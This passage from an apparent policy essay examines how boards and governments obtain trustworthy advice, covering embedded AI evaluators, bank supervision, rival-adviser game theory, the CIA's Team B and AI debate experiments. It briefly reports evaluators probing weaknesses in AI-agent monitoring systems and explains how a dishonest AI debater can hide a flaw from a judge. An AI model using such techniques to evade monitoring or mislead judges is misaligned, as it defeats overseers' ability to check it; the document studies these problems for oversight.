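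METR has so far shown little sign of deference to the companies it evaluates. In May 2026 it found that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on the use of the model provided little evidence. In a three-week exercise inside each of the two companies, METR staff also tried to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents, and both times they found new vulnerabilities. Companies have good reason to welcome findings like these, since they can fix the vulnerabilities. The arrangement would face a much harder test if an evaluator found that a company should stop training its next model.

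### Who is told what

Strictly speaking, an AI company's principal is its board. The public bears some of the risk but is not a principal, and a legislature can direct the company only by making law. So far, embedded evaluators have produced most of their work for the public, which has the least power to act on it.

Transluce's arrangement does more for the board. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access directly to that committee. This is a real improvement for a company where a director testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The benefit still depends on the committee reading the findings and being willing to overrule managers. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they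 have little influence on companies' decisions.

The public receives much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it, a wider power than "narrow redactions" suggests. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

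In March 2026, by contrast, METR had found only five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. The redactions were mostly to protect intellectual property, and METR thought they were appropriately labelled. The November report concerned how fast the company was improving its models, which is much closer to its trade secrets. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't look at the data and reach a different view, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

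Anthropic's general reason for withholding information is that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. If the information could do that, publishing it might speed up the race that worries the evaluators, so the public also has an interest in some secrecy. Information held by evaluators can also be stolen. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

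Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the omitted material was too sensitive to give the committee. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He conceded the case against publication but said Anthropic could still show the report to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He added that the company's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI firms put competition ahead of public safety.

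Byrne is right to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure. The harm Anthropic describes comes from rivals reading the evidence, which they wouldn't do if the committee kept it secret. Anthropic could answer that committees leak and that MPs would struggle to interpret raw training data. A technical adviser bound to secrecy could address much of both problems, as CBO's analysts do when they handle confidential records for Congress.

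### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two have similar working conditions but very different powers. American bank examiners work for a government, have a legal right to the bank's records and can have it ordered to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove them. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR does have the advantage of being able to publish its findings, while examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

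Examiners with a legal right to see everything may still be too deferential to use it fully. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Beim's report, based largely on interviews with the Fed's staff, described supervisors who deferred too much to banks, and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and less forceful in following them up. Staff also feared contradicting their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One person said that capture set in within three weeks on the job. Interviews at one institution can't show how much this contributed to the crisis.

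In their 2014 paper *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi measured the leniency of bank supervisors. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed timetable. Both rate the same bank on the same scale, so a regular difference between their ratings probably comes from the supervisors. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid.

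The researchers traced the gap to the weight state examiners gave the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for the popular explanation that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work there. An examiner can therefore be lenient out of concern for the effects of a harsh finding. Similarly, an evaluator who thinks one AI company is more careful than its rivals might hesitate to publish something that would help those rivals, even with no money at stake.

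AI companies could copy the banks' rotation by having two organisations examine the same safety claim in turn. A persistent difference between their conclusions would show that one was more lenient, though not which was right. OpenAI has instead given its four assessors mostly different tasks, so their reports will allow few such comparisons.

### Government testers

A government tester can survive without donors or a company's goodwill, but it may still need the company's permission to examine a model. In the written answer *USA: Anthropic* (UK Parliament, 2026), a minister told MPs that Britain's AI Security Institute maintains relationships with AI developers and tests the most capable models before release. The institute's access depends largely on those relationships.

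A government tester that designs its own tests of a model's abilities can describe them and their results without revealing how the company trained the model. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, by contrast, relies on the company's internal data, so Anthropic has far more to redact. But ability tests don't show whether the company's staff monitor the model properly or tell their board the truth.

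The European Union has gone further towards a legal right of access. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most general AI models, request access to them, including their source code, and fine a company that refuses. This power makes access harder to withdraw, but the Commission still needs people who can interpret what they find. METR already gives technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office. In Britain, the Commons letter about the Hugging Face incident asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering new legal requirements.

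The same letter raised a conflict of interest on the government's side. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. The committee's chair asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs.

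## Rival human advisers: the theory and the CIA's Team B exercise

Budget offices, auditors and embedded evaluators are supposed to be neutral, and much of their design is meant to keep them that way. A principal can instead accept that every adviser has interests, and consult rival advisers: two or more advisers with different interests who brief the same principal and can contradict each other. Courts work this way, and don't expect a defence lawyer to be impartial. Economists have worked out when rival advisers should tell a principal more than a single adviser would, and in 1976 the CIA tried a version of the method on its estimates of Soviet nuclear forces.

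### One biased adviser

Suppose the owners of the block of flats have to set a budget for roof repairs. The right amount is somewhere between 0 and 1, in units of $100,000, and every value is equally likely. The management company knows the right amount and the owners don't. The company earns commission on building work, so it always wants them to spend 0.1 more than the right amount. They can't check what it says, and it faces no penalty for lying.

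Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can credibly say. If the owners believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to the truth. Owners who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the company would add 0.2, and so on until its figures meant nothing. The owners can still believe the company if it says only which of a few ranges the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1, there can be at most two ranges, which must meet at 0.3.

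When the company says "below 0.3", the owners choose the middle of that range, 0.15. When it says "above 0.3", they choose 0.65. The gap between these two budgets keeps the company honest because it can no longer exaggerate by a little. If the truth is 0.25, the company wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". If the truth is 0.35, it wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "above". At exactly 0.3 it wants 0.4, halfway between the two budgets. A split at 0.5 would fail because the owners would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a company that knew the truth was 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would falsely say "above".

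The same calculation shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Lengths of 0.3 and 0.7 satisfy this. Three ranges would need lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which always add up to more than 1. A company with a bias of only 0.01 could use seven ranges, and one with a bias of 0.25 or more could say nothing believable. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem stands.

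With two ranges, the owners miss the right budget by 0.145 on average. They would miss by 0.25 if they heard nothing and always chose 0.5, but by only 0.1 if they let the company set the budget itself. That smaller error is another reason why a principal with one adviser may sensibly approve whatever the adviser proposes.

### A second adviser

The owners might also ask the roofing contractor, who knows as much as the company and wants them to overspend by even more. The contractor gains from the company's exaggerations, so has no reason to correct them. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, show that consulting two advisers with biases in the same direction is never better than consulting one. Their result assumes that both advisers know the truth. In practice, a second adviser with the same bias can still correct honest mistakes, as when the contractor notices a rotten beam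 that the company missed.

Now suppose the owners also ask their treasurer, who plans to sell soon and wants to spend 0.1 too little. Krishna and Morgan show that a second adviser with the opposite bias always helps. The advisers in their model speak in turn, but the gain is easiest to see if the two report separately. The company says whether the truth is above or below 0.2, and the treasurer says whether it is above or below 0.8. The owners then choose 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and neither adviser gains by lying. The owners can believe the company when it says the roof needs very little, or the treasurer when the treasurer says it needs a great deal, because each report goes against the adviser's bias.

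| Whom the owners hear | Average miss |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 |
| The company | 0.145 |
| The company and the contractor | No better than 0.145 |
| The company and the treasurer, reporting separately | 0.11 |

Krishna and Morgan also show that two advisers who each speak once, in turn, never reveal everything. If the owners rely on the second adviser, that adviser can slant the answer, and if they ignore the second, nobody checks the first. Letting the first adviser reply can solve this.

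Here is one set of rules that works in the example. The company names a figure, and the treasurer either accepts it or names a lower one. If the company then concedes, the owners adopt the lower figure. If it insists, the owners adopt its original figure or the treasurer's figure plus 0.2, whichever is higher.

Say the truth is 0.5, so the company wants 0.6 and the treasurer 0.4. If the company honestly says 0.5 and the treasurer says 0.4, the company insists and gets 0.6, so the treasurer would have done better to accept. If the company says 0.6, the treasurer answers 0.5. The company can then have 0.5 by conceding or 0.7 by insisting, and these are equally far from what it wants, so it has gained nothing by exaggerating. The owners get the right figure without checking a single fact. (These rules fail if the truth is above 0.8, because adding 0.2 would overshoot the scale.)

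AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a less informed judge, rests on a similar hope. But the owners need to know a lot about their advisers for the rules to work. The 0.2 in the rules is twice each adviser's bias, so owners who misjudged the biases would set the wrong penalty. The rules also depend on the company and the treasurer not striking a deal with each other.

### Claims that can be checked

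Advisers can often support what they say with evidence that is hard to fake, such as a photograph of a cracked beam. The danger is then that they will withhold evidence rather than lie, and a sceptical principal can counter this even with only one adviser. If owners know that the company has an inspection report, they can assume the worst until they see it. The company will therefore show them any report that is better than the worst case.

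Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between advisers may be unnecessary when the principal is this shrewd and also knows which facts matter and what the adviser wants. Enron's directors could not have used the method on the deals that managers left off their list, because they did not know anything was missing.

For a less shrewd principal, competition alone is generally not enough either, because two advisers may both prefer to hide the same fact. Competition works if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, at least one adviser must want the principal to know it. In the roof example, the company produces the photograph if the roof is rotten, and the treasurer produces it if the roof is sound. The owners then need far less expertise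 of their own, so this result is the most useful one for a principal who lacks expertise.

### Paying people to look

The discussion so far has assumed that the advisers already have the information. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, asks who will gather it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) later developed his argument at length in *Advocates*.

Suppose a government can shift its energy policy towards nuclear power, shift it towards coal, or leave it alone. Looking for evidence in favour of each shift costs an investigator $12,000 worth of effort and succeeds 60% of the time. The government makes a shift only if it has evidence for that shift and none for the other, because opposing findings cancel out.

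It hires one neutral investigator and pays $50,000 if the findings lead to a change. An investigator who looks only at nuclear power has a 60% chance of being paid, worth $30,000, and clears $18,000 after the $12,000 cost of the search. One who looks at both sides has only a 48% chance, because finding evidence on both sides leaves policy unchanged. That chance is worth $24,000, which only covers the cost of two searches, so the investigator looks at just one side. Tirole shows that when a search is more likely than not to succeed, no scheme that pays according to the decision can make one person search both sides.

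The government can get both searches done by hiring two advocates and promising each of them $50,000 if policy moves their way. Each wins when their own search succeeds and the other's fails. This happens 24% of the time, so each advocate's expected payment is $12,000, just enough to cover the cost of the search. The government then has all the evidence that either search could find.

A government that could pay for evidence directly would not need advocates. For example, a payment of $20,000 for each piece found would cover one investigator's costs of looking for evidence on both sides. Tirole answers that nobody can say in advance what good evidence will look like, so governments and clients tend to reward people for the outcome, as when a lawyer earns more for winning. This argument is convincing for energy policy but less so for Gujarat's pollution audits, where the researchers could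 pay for accuracy.

Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their case. An environment ministry that discovers how expensive it is to cut pollution has no reason to mention it. If the industry's side finds nothing, the government sees no evidence and leaves policy alone when it should have acted. Tirole expects rivalry to produce this kind of inaction too often. A single investigator who can discard evidence tends to cause unneeded change instead, by dropping one of two opposing findings to show that the work achieved something.

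### When the inspector and the inspected make a deal

All of this assumes that advisers don't cooperate against the principal. In 1986 Tirole published the first formal model of collusion in a three-level organisation of principal, supervisor and agent. The Nobel Prize committee's background paper (2014) on his work explains how he and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied it to regulators.

Suppose a supplier makes an extra $10 million if the ministry believes the supplier's costs are high, and an inspector finds proof that they are low. The supplier would pay the inspector up to $10 million to hide the proof, either in cash or through a well-paid job later. The ministry can outbid the supplier by offering the inspector a $10 million reward for such proof, but then it gives the inspector everything it saves.

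The alternative is to reduce what the supplier stands to lose. If the ministry reimburses costs, the supplier gains little from appearing to have high costs and has little reason to bribe anyone, though it also has little reason to save money. Tirole uses the same logic to explain why governments bind officials with rigid rules. A rule that always takes the lowest bid makes no use of what a procurement officer knows about quality, but it removes the discretion that a supplier might bribe the officer to misuse.

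This kind of collusion depends on someone gaining from silence. In Tirole's example, an agency learns that a polluting project would be very profitable, and environmentalists want it to keep that secret. If the project would instead clean up pollution, and the agency learns that it is cheap, environmentalists want everyone to know. A principal can therefore ask who would benefit if a given channel found something and didn't report it.

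Rival advocates can also collude. In the energy example, each advocate at best breaks even by competing. If the coal advocate agrees to sit out, the nuclear advocate has a 60% chance of $50,000 and clears $18,000 on average. They can split that money and swap roles next time. The government would see a series of strong, unopposed cases, much as it would if one side were right.

### Team B

American intelligence agencies pool their judgements in National Intelligence Estimates. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had been adding long-range missiles for a decade, and the agencies disagreed about why. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* reports that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought the estimates had been too low. The board wrote to President Ford in August 1975 to propose a rival analysis.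 William Colby, then head of the CIA, resisted. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the proposal in May 1976 over the objections of his senior analysts, according to Fandom's *Team B*.

Three panels of outsiders received the same secret data as the agencies' own analysts, who became Team A. Two panels studied technical subjects, Soviet low-altitude air defence and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, which became famous as Team B, studied the Soviet leaders' aims and was led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard.

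Pipes and the organisers chose people who already thought the official view too relaxed, as the team's report acknowledged. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that those present on 18 August included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official. Pipes also recruited Paul Nitze, a veteran critic of arms agreements with Moscow.

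The instructions were slanted in the same direction. According to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team was to see whether it could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested. Nobody appointed a team to see whether those aims were less ambitious than estimated.

Team B argued that the CIA counted weapons carefully but paid too little attention to what Soviet leaders wrote and believed. In its view, American analysts assumed that the Soviets thought as they did and wanted enough missiles to deter an attack. Team B concluded that Moscow meant to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Power Line, a conservative blog, quotes Team B's judgement that the Soviet Union was "preparing for a Third World War as if it were unavoidable" and might reach a degree of military superiority within ten years.

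The two sides met at CIA headquarters that autumn. Team A had sent fairly junior analysts to face generals and former senior officials, and by Pipes's account the analysts were "badly mauled". The outcome reflected who argued better and perhaps who held higher rank, so it is weak evidence about Soviet intentions. Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues admitted in their report that they had not had enough time and that the work had flaws, but they stood by its criticisms.

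Team B finished its report on 1 December 1976, and the official estimate followed on 21 December, according to the list in *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*. Ford had lost the election a month before the report was finished, so the president the exercise was meant to help was about to leave office. The *New York Times* reported the story within days of the official estimate.

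That estimate took a darker view of Soviet aims than earlier ones had. Team B's influence is hard to judge because some military intelligence chiefs already agreed with it, including George Keegan of the air force, who had briefed the team. Bush then tried a different format. He explained in a *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* that the next estimate would set out two general lines of argument, to help readers understand the dispute rather than to settle it. This gave the principal more than a forced consensus would have, and it needed no outside team.

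### What later evidence showed

Team B's specific forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235, as Anne Hessing Cahn and John Prados reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1993. It found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. It thought that money constrained Moscow much less than it constrained the West. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976.

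Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, reviewed the declassified record in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* and concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate had proved wrong, and that the errors always exaggerated the threat. Garthoff had long favoured better relations with Moscow, but the bomber figures don't depend on his politics. In 2008 Pavel Podvig reached a similar view of Soviet missiles from a Soviet official's papers, which showed that the missiles were not accurate enough to destroy America's missiles in their silos.

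The record on doctrine is more mixed. *Team B*, an encyclopaedia article, quotes a later writer who thinks Russian sources prove that the team was fundamentally correct on the key issues, despite some mistakes. The Soviet general staff did plan in detail for fighting a nuclear war if one came, but that doesn't mean it expected to win. John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon in the early 1990s and concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the leadership feared nuclear war.

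Team B's criticism of the CIA's methods has held up better than its own conclusions. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an internal CIA review, said that Team B had not documented its case and called its charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". But the review found Team B nearly right that the agencies made too little effort to understand Soviet motives.

A CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. The advisory board had therefore added a second adviser who erred in the same direction as the first, but by more. Krishna and Morgan expect no benefit in that case. A team of doves would have been more useful. Nobody could be sure of that in 1976, and the board had some reason for its choice, because the estimates of the late 1960s had predicted too few Soviet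 missiles. This uncertainty was a good argument for appointing both a team of hawks and a team of doves.

### Pipes's defence

The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the episode and criticised the team as one-sided, but did not try to judge which side was right. Pipes defended the choice of members in *Team B*, a 1986 *Commentary* article, arguing that the official analysts had already put the other view, so a balanced team would have had little to add. He said the purpose was to test whether the evidence supported a different reading of Soviet strategy, and he still believed that it did.

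The theory of advocates supports part of this. Advocates are supposed to be partial, so objecting to Team B's hawkishness is a bit like objecting that a prosecutor wants a conviction. But a prosecutor faces a defence lawyer. Team A had to give a fair estimate on behalf of several agencies, some of which leaned towards Team B. Team B was therefore arguing against something closer to a committee of judges than an opposing advocate. The exercise also lacked a decision-maker with time to hear the arguments.

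No one could check the main claim either, because a photograph can show a missile silo but not what a leader would do in a crisis. The panel on missile accuracy should have done better, since its question had a definite answer. It argued that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the CIA had assumed, but in 1985 the *National Journal* reported that the CIA had decided one of the main ones, the SS-19, was less accurate than the agency had come to believe. The prospect of being checked ten years later does little to discipline an adviser.

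### Multiple advocacy

Four years before Team B, the political scientist Alexander George described what such an exercise would need in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He argued that presidents should organise disagreement among their officials rather than try to abolish it, as many reformers wanted. He thought this would work only if no side had a large advantage in rank, staff, information or bargaining skill, if the president took part and kept the process honest, and if there was time for a proper argument. Team B's debate with the CIA met none of these conditions very well.

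George wanted somebody, probably the national security adviser, to oversee the process. This person would find a supporter for any option that had none, strengthen a side that was too weak to make its case, and bring in outsiders when everyone inside agreed. That person could not also push a policy, because the others would stop trusting the process.

He also listed ways advice can fail even when a president has many advisers. They may settle their differences in private and present a unanimous recommendation, so the president never learns they disagreed. This has the same effect as collusion, though the advisers may only want to spare a busy president an argument. Or the president may hear several opinions that all draw on one source of information, which leaves the information monopoly in place.

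I. M. Destler replied in the same journal that a president has limited time and may have good reasons not to want every dispute argued in front of him. Officials who expect to lose can also bypass the process by leaking or acting on their own authority. George's scheme can help a president who wants better advice and doesn't know how to get it, but it does little if the president prefers to hear agreement.

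### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A principal who hears no disagreement can appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to attack the favoured plan. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk pooled experiments that compared this with giving people only an expert's recommendation. Those who also heard a devil's advocate made better decisions. Schwenk found no such overall advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic has to present a complete rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Finding faults in a plan seems to be enough, and it takes less work than designing another one.

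Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested in 2001 whether an assigned critic does as well as someone who really disagrees. They had small groups discuss a case, with one member of each group taking a minority position. That member either held the position sincerely or argued it as a devil's advocate, and the researchers varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's true opinion. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more solutions, and more original ones, than groups with any version of the devil's advocate. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further arguments for what they already believed.

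In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied what groups choose to read, which matters more for a principal seeking information. Groups that agree tend to ask for articles supporting the choice they have already made. Real disagreement among members reduced this bias considerably, more than a devil's advocate did.

These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared an assigned critic with no critic at all. An assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than someone who really disagrees. Nemeth's experiments counted ideas rather than correct decisions, though, so they don't show that the groups with real dissenters would have chosen better.

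George Ball's experience in Lyndon Johnson's administration suggests that labeling someone a devil's advocate can itself do harm. Ball, the under secretary of state, sincerely opposed the war in Vietnam and said so for years. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy at the time, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues came to treat him as the in-house devil's advocate. They could then hear his objections as part of a role. Ball could feel that he had spoken up and the others could feel that they had listened, while the war continued.

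The label can also protect people. An official who contradicts a minister may lose their career, a risk that participants in an experiment don't face. Someone told to find fault can say things that a sincere critic would be afraid to say, so a junior analyst with real doubts may welcome the assignment.

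## Experiments with AI systems that debate before a judge

Team B and George Ball argued with people who knew roughly as much as they did. A board that relies on AI systems may have to choose between advisers that understand the subject far better than anyone on the board. AI debate is a procedure for that situation. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

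*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict would be the reward, so a system would learn to give answers that hold up against a capable critic. After training, it could answer without a debate. A board with rival AI advisers would instead listen to the debate before deciding. Both uses depend on the judge usually picking the right side.

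### How a debate is supposed to work

The debate is a zero-sum game in which both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information.

In one of the paper's examples, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters have followed a single line of disagreement to a fact the judge can check, without comparing the beaches or hotels.

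Irving and colleagues hoped that in such a game it would be "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting primes shows why that might be so. There are six from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where she is lying.

| Round | Alice's claim | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seven primes in 0–15: four in 0–7 and three in 8–15 | 8–15 |
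| 2 | Three in 8–15: two in 8–11 and one in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 3 | Two in 8–11: one in 8–9 and one in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 4 | One in 8–9: the number 9 | The number 9 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 9 is 3 × 3. Doubling the range adds one round, so about twenty rounds would settle a count across a million numbers.

Irving and colleagues also proved a general version. A judge working alone can settle questions that are quick to compute (the class P), and a judge who is shown an answer can settle questions whose answers are quick to check (the class NP). If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice wins on question q if she can say something that makes the judge H side with her whatever Bob replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further statement extends the formula and the range of questions that debate can settle. If the number of statements can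 grow moderately with the size of the question, perfect play settles everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

In a modest first test, two programs took turns revealing a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier that acted as the judge. With six random pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4% of digits. When an honest program and a lying one chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to name its false digit at the start. Much of the benefit therefore came from making both sides commit to an answer.

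### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, and this lets a dishonest one split a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscated-argument problem with a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. One debater, Alice, says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can only guess which. If he guesses badly, the judge finds no error and Alice wins. The problem also arose unprompted in earlier experiments.

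In prover-estimator debate, the proposed solution, Bob estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right and loses that amount if she is wrong.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She earns 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, so hiding the flaw earns her nothing. If all ten parts were true and she knew it, she would earn 0.1 every time. The full procedure repeats this over several levels and needs a human verdict only at the last level.

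The drawback is that some sound arguments fail too. Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of an argument, which may be enough to defeat a conclusion that needs every part to be exactly right. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Three of the paper's authors later found an error in the main theorem, caused by the paper's definition of stability, and published a corrected version in July 2026.

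*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a successor procedure with a claim that stands if most published papers support it. If Alice asserts that 66 of 99 papers support the claim when most do not, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance by checking ten. If she had asserted that only 50 papers support it, one mistake would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can show that her case is this fragile, and she then loses.

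Li and colleagues also proved that any such procedure needs more checks when an argument has more levels or is more fragile, meaning that fewer errors can overturn it. In the example with 66 papers, the chance of catching a lie is one in four at each level, so five levels of similar claims would take on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates. No procedure can do substantially better unless it assumes something about how human judgement works.

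A director can use this test without the mathematics by asking an adviser how many of the supporting facts would have to be wrong for the recommendation to change.

### Debate and consultancy up to 2024

In early experiments with human judges, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Later researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which in most experiments is wrong half the time. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported similar gains in 2024 with AI debaters. The same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues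 found that when AI judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer without one.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with one consultant. Most people who use AI are already in this position. But a consultant that has to defend a wrong answer half the time is worse than most real advisers, so comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better than it would against a typical adviser. Some newer experiments let the consultant argue for whichever answer it chooses.

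### Human judges improve a little

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked each to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. In the debate group, two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn, and the judge chose again. In the consultancy group, one copy argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions.

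| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with judges voting in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so its score would have risen to 50% even if the debate had merely confused people into guessing. The consultancy group could not have improved this way. The percentages imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

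Other results from the same study make a real effect more plausible. The groups that voted also improved significantly, though their votes reuse some of the same people's answers. Of the judges who had read a debate and were at least 75% confident in their answer, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges. Consultancy, by contrast, made people more confident without making them more accurate, which may be the worse outcome for a board that hears from only one adviser.

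The voting results are relevant to boards, which decide in groups. The researchers also had some judges discuss their answers after reading the debate, and accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. In panels of identical AI judges that had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. A board that tried using such debates could collect written votes before anyone spoke.

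### When AI judges benefit

Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges in the same study, despite what the paper's title suggests. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported a more favourable result. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree with the solution. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its own solution with no critic present. Each judge's score was the average of its performance on correct solutions and on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

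Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and did not change it in the other two. In those three pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals added nothing.

Unlike the others, the successful pairings combined a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones with a judge that checked what the critic said. One of the judges that did not improve had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Something similar may have happened in Java, where villagers seemed to watch officials less closely once they could leave the job to an auditor.

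These results seem to contradict what Carro and colleagues found for AI judges, but the two experiments asked for different things.

| | Carro and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two factual statements | Decide whether a solution to a problem is correct |
| Positions | Assigned, so one side always argues for a falsehood | Each side argues for what it thinks |
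| What the judge can check | Little beyond its own memory | The solution itself, line by line |
| Comparison | The judge's answer before the debate | A judge who hears only the solver |
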